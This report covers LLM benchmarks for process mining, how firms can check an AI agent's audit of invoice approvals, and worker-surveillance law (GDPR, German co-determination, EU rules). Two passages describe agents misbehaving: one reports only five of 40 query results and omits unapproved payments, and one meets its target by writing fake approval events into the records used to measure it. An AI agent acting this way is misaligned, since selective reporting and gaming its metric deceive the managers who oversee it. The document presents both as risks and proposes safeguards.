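*PM-LLM-Benchmark* has 52 prompts for tasks such as describing a process, finding anomalies and deriving rules from a log summary. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 out of 10 and GPT-4o scored 8.3. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, without an answer key.

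Small models that need no more than 8 GB of memory averaged 8.5 on textbook questions about process mining, about the same as much larger open models, but scored around 2 when they had to derive rules from a log summary. A fluent explanation of conformance checking is therefore poor evidence that a model can do it. The benchmark left out some tasks that the best models of the time could not do, such as applying the alpha algorithm.

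Berti (2025) reported in *Introducing PM-LLM-Benchmark v2.0* that scores on the first version had largely levelled off between 9 and 10. On harder prompts, the best models, OpenAI's o1 models, reached only about 7.5 in January 2025. Those models are now well out of date, so this score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Even with better models, the grading method can miss errors caused by omissions in the log summary. The judge sees only the answer and the question, which contains the summary. If the summary omits the 100 bypasses, the judge cannot detect that "every invoice was approved" is false. Berti and colleagues compared five judges and found that they tended to agree, but all five could accept a wrong answer of this kind.

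Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining*, avoided a judge by using examples with known answers. They took valid traces from 15,857 process models and made others anomalous by swapping two activities. In a second task, the language model had to say whether one activity could properly follow another at any later point. An invoice for a rejected order is wrong, for instance, however often it occurs. The scores are F1 averaged over valid and anomalous examples:

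| Method | Whole traces | Pairs of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, six examples in the prompt | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, six examples in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Either model after training on the task | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Both models are small and old, so the near-random results with prompting don't apply to current ones. The test is also an imperfect measure of whether a model can detect skipped approvals, since Rebmann and colleagues never created an anomalous trace by deleting a step. A model could do well at spotting swapped activities and still accept the trace "register, score, pay", which has no approval. The invented log has only three variants, so if the model judged each variant once, a single wrong answer could misclassify up to 1,705 invoices.

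*Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (Kumar, Zhao and Dobariya, 2025) tested language models on a mortgage process diagram that contained deliberate mistakes. Human graders gave o3 15 out of 15, while three other models scored between 4 and 9 and reported some errors that did not exist. The test used one diagram and no event log, but it shows why an auditor should check the problems a model reports as well as look for those it missed.

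### Judging one AI system through another

If the example firm uses an agent to study its invoice tool, AI systems affect both the approvals and what managers learn about them. Suppose the agent runs 40 queries and reports five of the results. The event log contains the tool's scores, but there is no record of why the agent left out the other 35 results. One of them might have been the list of 300 payments made without a human decision.

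Separating the agents can make this harder to notice. If the first agent's code excludes cases that look incomplete, the second agent, which never sees the code, may describe the result as covering all invoices. PMAx shows the code to the user, but a user who chose the system because they can't program may not be able to judge it. *Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era* (2024) describes the underlying trade-off between agent workflows, which aim for the best possible output, and scientific workflows, which aim for reproducibility.

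Human analysts also choose what to report, and few document everything they leave out. But a manager can question an analyst who is accountable for the work, while a model's explanation of its choices may not describe what caused them. Many firms may also use the same model and so miss the same things.

The firm can make the analysis easier to check in several ways:

| Safeguard | What it provides | What it can miss |
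|---|---|---|
| Save every query and result, including those left out of the report | Anyone can rerun the figures and see what the agent omitted | Questions the agent never asked |
| Run fixed rule tests every quarter | Managers get the number of payments without a human decision, whatever the agent reports | Problems for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Have a person examine a random sample of invoices | A check that does not depend on the agent's choices | Rare problems |
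| Use a different model from the one under examination | Less risk that both systems make the same errors | Errors that the two models share |

A sample of 60 invoices could easily miss a handful of bypasses, so it can't replace the fixed rule test.

The firm can also test directly which findings the agent reports. It adds 20 invoices without a decision to a copy of a clean log, asks the agent an open question such as "What problems does this process have?", and counts how often the report mentions these invoices over repeated runs. If the agent finds them only when asked about approvals, the firm shouldn't treat a general report that mentions no such invoices as evidence that there are none.

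These safeguards apply to the analysis and can't supply facts missing from the log, such as whether Weber opened an invoice before approving it.

### From findings to actions

An agent that can find missing approvals could also act on them, for instance by blocking payments. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, propose a research agenda for this step, which they call event-to-action process mining. They argue that a model of past behaviour does not by itself justify an intervention, and that an agent should produce a "governed action recommendation" with five parts. For the invented firm, it might look like this:

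| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Block every payment without a recorded decision by a person |
| Predicted consequences | Fewer bypasses, but some late payments |
| Strength of the evidence | Past association only, since nobody has tested the block |
| Conditions | The finance director must approve it |
| Audit trail | The query, the version of the log and the resulting 300 invoices |

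The agent may also decide to wait for more evidence, ask for approval or refuse. Waiting would be sensible here if managers approve some invoices by e-mail, because the block would then delay properly approved payments.

Yang and colleagues want researchers to develop a process representation that links events and objects, a record of the evidence for an action, a record of permissions and privacy limits, and tests that reward justified restraint. They propose a benchmark, E2A-Bench, in which acting, waiting, asking or refusing can be the right answer. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that agents can tell which is right.

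It does identify a risk that matters for approvals: an agent may satisfy a formal rule by exploiting a loophole in the logging system. If the firm rewards its agent for reducing the number of payments without a decision, and the agent can write to the approval system, it could meet the target by adding decision events without anyone reviewing an invoice. The agent should therefore have no write access to the records used to measure its success.

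People also adapt once agents start to intervene. Staff who know that the agent blocks payments that lack a decision may approve invoices faster to avoid the block, replacing skipped approvals with cursory ones. Yang and colleagues therefore want tests to measure the quality of actions after people have responded to them. The finance director, who has to approve the agent's recommendation, could likewise do so without reading the query behind it.

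## Limits from worker surveillance, data protection and co-determination

The column that tells an analyst whether a person approved an invoice also tells her which person it was. Tests of human oversight therefore create a detailed record of how each approver works:

| Data in the log | Question about approvals | What it reveals about Weber |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening an invoice to the decision | Was there time to read it? | How fast he works |
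| Overrides | Do approvers ever depart from the recommendation? | How often he disagrees with the tool |
| Handovers | Did the invoice reach a person? | Whom he works with |
| Timestamps | Did the approval come before the payment? | When he starts, pauses and goes home |

Ranking approvers by such figures would be unreliable as well as intrusive. Suppose five approvers made the invented firm's 1,700 human decisions, 340 each. At the overall override rate of 1.5%, each would override the tool about five times on average, but by chance alone one might do so once and another ten times.

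### What Cracked Labs found in Celonis's software

Some vendors' products already include such measures. *Monitoring, Streamlining and Reorganizing Work with Digital Technology* (Christl, 2023), written for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, examines Celonis's software. It draws on public material: software documentation, training videos, marketing, and applications that other firms offer through Celonis's marketplace.

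Some of the examples identified no workers. In a demonstration with about 143,000 insurance claims, users could compare branch offices but saw no employees' names. Others went down to the individual:

- A helpdesk application compared two named employees' work and their average time per task, under the menu item "Employee Productivity". The names appear to be demonstration data.
- A demonstration by the consultancy KPMG used almost 1.6 million records of what 705 employees had done in SAP. Its apparent purpose was to see how a client had taken to new software, but users could filter the records by employee.
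- A timecard application listed employees who had not submitted their timecards and ranked supervisors by how many of their staff were on the list.
- A module called "PI Social" showed a user's most frequent activities, the times of day when they happened, and who had passed on the cases. The "users" in the documentation's example seem to be groups, but Christl concludes that the module could show individuals too.

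Christl argues that the software can harm workers even if it never displays their names. An employer can use the results to speed up work, reduce employees' discretion, outsource tasks or replace people more easily, which weakens their bargaining position. A manager whose team compares badly with another is likely to pass the pressure on to its members. Managers may also present a harsh decision as the result of objective data, although someone chose what to measure.

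In a 2022 white paper quoted by Christl, Celonis says that customers decide which data to upload and are "in full control" of any personal data. The company says it designed the software with data protection in mind, and advises customers to select only the data they need and use filters to anonymise or pseudonymise it. Christl agrees that employers bear the main responsibility, but points out that Celonis's own documentation "encourages" customers to include user IDs in its simulation module because the IDs improve the results.

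The study is good evidence of what the software could do in 2023, but Christl says it remains largely unclear how many employers used it that way. The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the work, and the union federation UNI Europa was a partner. Their involvement matters more for the discussion of risks than for the list of functions, which comes from the vendors' own material. The software also changes. By 2023, Celonis's application for measuring productivity on desktop computers showed results only for teams, although earlier versions appear to have let users filter by employee. Celonis has since added the analysis of AI agents.

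### What the GDPR requires of the employer

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that links events to an identifiable worker, even if the log uses codes instead of names. The GDPR allows tests of approvals under certain conditions.

The employer needs a lawful basis, and consent is a weak one because employees can rarely refuse freely. With Celonis's desktop-recording software, for example, employees tick a box before recording starts and can pause it later, but a status report shows the employer who has paused. A legitimate interest in preventing wrong payments is a better basis, if the analysis is necessary and the workers' interests do not outweigh the employer's.

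**Purpose limitation** requires the employer to specify in advance what the data is for and not to reuse it for an incompatible purpose. If the invented firm logs Weber's name to keep its accounts traceable, checking whether invoices were approved is close to that purpose, but using the log to set his bonus is not. Christl warns that software that quickly connects many systems can undermine this principle.

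**Data minimisation** limits the data to what the purpose requires. An analyst counting the 300 invoices that the firm paid without a human decision needs to know only whether each account belongs to a person. She must also tell people apart to test segregation of duties, but she can do that with codes instead of names. She needs names only when someone has to ask an approver what happened.

If the analysis is likely to create a high risk for workers, the employer must carry out an **impact assessment** before starting the analysis. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list systematic monitoring and data about vulnerable people, including employees, among the signs of high risk. Two such signs are usually enough to require an assessment. If the employer dismissed someone largely because of a computed score, Article 22 on automated decisions could also apply, since the SCHUFA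 ruling interpreted it broadly.

German employers have often used a works agreement, a contract with the elected works council, as their legal basis for using staff data. According to CMS's *European Court of Justice*, German labour courts had mostly allowed such agreements some flexibility in applying the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice rejected this approach in December 2024, in case C-65/23, *MK v K GmbH* (2024). According to LexBlog, an employee sued after the employer and its works council agreed that certain staff data could go to the US parent company's server for use in Workday, a personnel system. The Court held that works agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles, including lawfulness, and that courts can review them in full.

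Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200. PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement* explains that the employer had unnecessarily sent more data than the agreement allowed. The court did not review the agreement because the employee had narrowed his claim at the hearing, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. It is therefore still unclear how detailed such agreements must be. But a works council's consent cannot make an unlawful ranking of approvers lawful.

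### The German works council's right to decide

Separately from the GDPR, section 87(1) no. 6 of the German Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

The Federal Labour Court treats a device as "designed" to monitor employees if it is objectively suited to monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. In 2018 the court applied this test to attendance records in an ordinary spreadsheet. Process mining software that reads a column of user names would therefore almost certainly meet the test, even if the employer wants only to find missing approvals.

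Identifying teams instead of individuals does not always avoid the rule, because the court has also applied it to data about small groups, where the pressure on the group reaches its individual members. Christl makes a similar point about comparing teams.

Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* notes that a works council has no general right to force negotiations over data protection. The council can insist on a say in whether and how the firm uses a monitoring system, but the employer remains responsible for making the data processing lawful. In a firm without a works council, nobody can exercise this co-determination right.

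### EU rules on algorithmic management in late 2026

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, so the invented firm might have to announce an AI agent that evaluates its approvers, but not the tool that scores its invoices. A fixed database query that ranks approvers would probably not count as AI. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, like the Act's other rules for these systems.

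Platform workers, such as delivery riders who get their jobs through an app, have broader rights. The Platform Work Directive gives them information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest those decisions. It does not cover workers in an ordinary invoice department. Member states had until the beginning of December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.

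The European Commission wants to address conventional workplaces in a Quality Jobs Act. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted* reports that a consultation, open until 28 September, covered transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. In late November, Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reported that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the text in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

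Unions want binding rules soon. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Finnish unions consider digital monitoring routine already, and that the head of their Brussels office fears the political climate will weaken the reforms. In the *Social Europe* article, two academics call for bans on intrusive surveillance, independent human review, and collective bargaining over how employers design and use these systems. They argue that a system can satisfy data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

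Employers can reply that the GDPR, the AI Act and national labour law already overlap, and that they need to know who approved a payment in order to prevent fraud. Fraud prevention is a strong reason to record names, since testing segregation of duties requires telling people apart, but it doesn't justify using the same data in appraisals. Some employers also don't trust AI or algorithmic systems with decisions about staff, including 49% of the small and mid-sized EU firms in an October survey that *Social Europe* cites.

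In March, the EESC, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion with a roadmap that aims to strengthen workers' rights and keep the digital transition competitive (EESC, 2026).

Rules outside the EU can be much lighter. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it, but the statute doesn't require agreement with a staff body. But the Australian state of Victoria has proposed regulating AI-driven employment decisions, according to Littler's *The Global Guide Quarterly (Quarter 3, 2026)* (2026).

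### Protecting names in a log

An employer can reduce what a log reveals about workers, but each safeguard makes some tests of approvals harder:

| Safeguard | What the analyst sees | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | "R17" instead of Weber | Asking the approver what happened |
| Role-level resources | "Approver" | Testing segregation of duties between people in the same role |
| Minimum group size | No figures for fewer than, say, ten people | Checking small teams |
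| k-anonymity | Only records that match at least k − 1 others | Finding rare paths |
| Differential privacy | Totals with random noise | Counting rare events and listing the cases |

Pseudonyms are easy to break inside a firm. A colleague who knows which two weeks an approver named Weber was on holiday can look for the pseudonym with no events in that period. Reports that meet a minimum group size can also reveal what one person did. If one report shows that ten approvers made 25 overrides in a month, and another shows 22 for the same group without Weber, then Weber made the other three. The firm therefore has to check new reports against those it has already released.

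In *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020) measured how distinctive cases are in 12 public logs in which each case belongs to a person, such as a patient or an applicant. They picked random details from each case and checked whether any other case matched them. In 11 of the 12 logs, more than 62% of cases could be unique.

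In a hospital log of 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis, the share depended heavily on what an attacker knew:

| Known about the patient | Unique cases |
|---|---|
| Four events with exact times | 100% |
| Four events with dates only | 31% |
| All events with dates only | 70% |
| All events, departments and age group, but no times | about 37% |
| All events and age group only | at most 9% |

The hospital had shifted the times before publishing the log, so the 100% applies only to an attacker whose times match the published ones. To identify a person from a unique case, the attacker must also know that the person is in the log and have the right details about them. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and they did not measure the risk to staff, who each appear in many cases. But co-workers and managers often know the kind of detail that such an attack requires.

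Storing dates instead of exact times lowers the risk considerably, but the analyst could no longer tell whether an approval came before or after a payment on the same day, or whether a review took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The firm could calculate the order and duration before discarding the exact times, then store only "approved before payment" and "under one minute".

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A method M satisfies it if, for any two logs L and L′ that differ only in one individual's data, and any set of results S,

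P(M(L) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(L′) ∈ S)

A small ε means the result would be nearly as likely without that individual, so it reveals little about them. To achieve this for a count, software commonly adds random noise in proportion to Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one individual could change the count.

The amount of noise needed depends on whom the firm wants to protect. If each individual accounts for one invoice, Δ is 1. With ε = 1, the noise stays within about ±3 in 95% of cases, so the firm can still report roughly 100 bypasses. But one clerk may have registered 200 invoices. Protecting the clerk's whole contribution raises Δ to 200 and the noise to about ±600, which makes a count of 100 meaningless.

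### When anonymisation hides every bypass

k-anonymity can conflict even more sharply with the search for missing approvals. Suppose the invented firm also logs reminders, queries and corrections, so that its 100 bypasses follow 20 variants with five invoices each. To protect privacy, the firm deletes every variant with fewer than ten cases. All 100 bypasses disappear, just as they do under a filter for rare variants.

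The deletion may not even protect the approvers, because the threshold counts invoices, not people. Weber could have approved all ten invoices with the same path. A threshold meant to protect workers has to count the different workers in each group.

The firm can avoid much of this conflict by testing the rule "pay only after decide" before applying the threshold of ten. If software runs the test on the full log and the firm publishes only the total, the 100 bypasses form a single group, well above the threshold. A total of three would still be hidden, so somebody must be able to follow up small numbers. Somebody must also see the full log to discover unexpected paths that no rule covers.

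### Who may see the full log

One solution is two-stage access, in which analysts normally work with pseudonyms and totals. If a test finds more than an agreed number of exceptions, a reviewer receives the invoice numbers and, where necessary, the names. The data protection officer and the works council could each hold half of the key that links pseudonyms to names, so that neither can use it alone. German law requires an employer who suspects a crime to document the grounds for suspicion before using staff data to investigate.

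Whoever reviews the log should not manage the people recorded in it. An internal auditor is an obvious choice but still works for the employer, so the works council should be able to see which queries the auditor ran. External auditors need a separate arrangement because they have to establish that the log is complete, which they can't do if the firm has deleted the rare cases.

A works agreement can also specify which questions the firm may use process mining to answer, limit how long it keeps the results, and ban their use in appraisals. The ban works better if managers never see an individual employee's figures, because a manager who has seen them may remember them when appraising that employee.

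In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) studied how managers, engineers, data scientists and workers negotiated algorithmic management in logistics. He divides the process into setting goals, producing data and analysing them. If the invented firm's works council joins only at the analysis stage, it will have missed the decision about what to log.

There is also a good case for giving workers the results. The log might show that approvers receive 40 invoices an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each, although many invoices have thirty pages of attachments. The works council could use this as evidence that the firm has too few approvers, without knowing anyone's speed. Workers can also correct mistakes in the analysis, such as by explaining that the approval form gives every check the same timestamp. Approvers could each see their own figures privately, since the GDPR already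 gives people a right to a copy of their data.

*Social Europe* cites an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms in which workers, managers and works councils discussed new technology together. The resulting designs were "judged to preserve productivity gains while improving job quality". This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than measurements taken after the designs' introduction would be.

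Employers may worry that staff who know about the tests will learn to pass them. This is a problem for planted errors, which work only if approvers cannot recognise them. The firm can still agree with the works council on how many false invoices to plant, in which quarter, and what happens to the results, without telling approvers which invoices are false.
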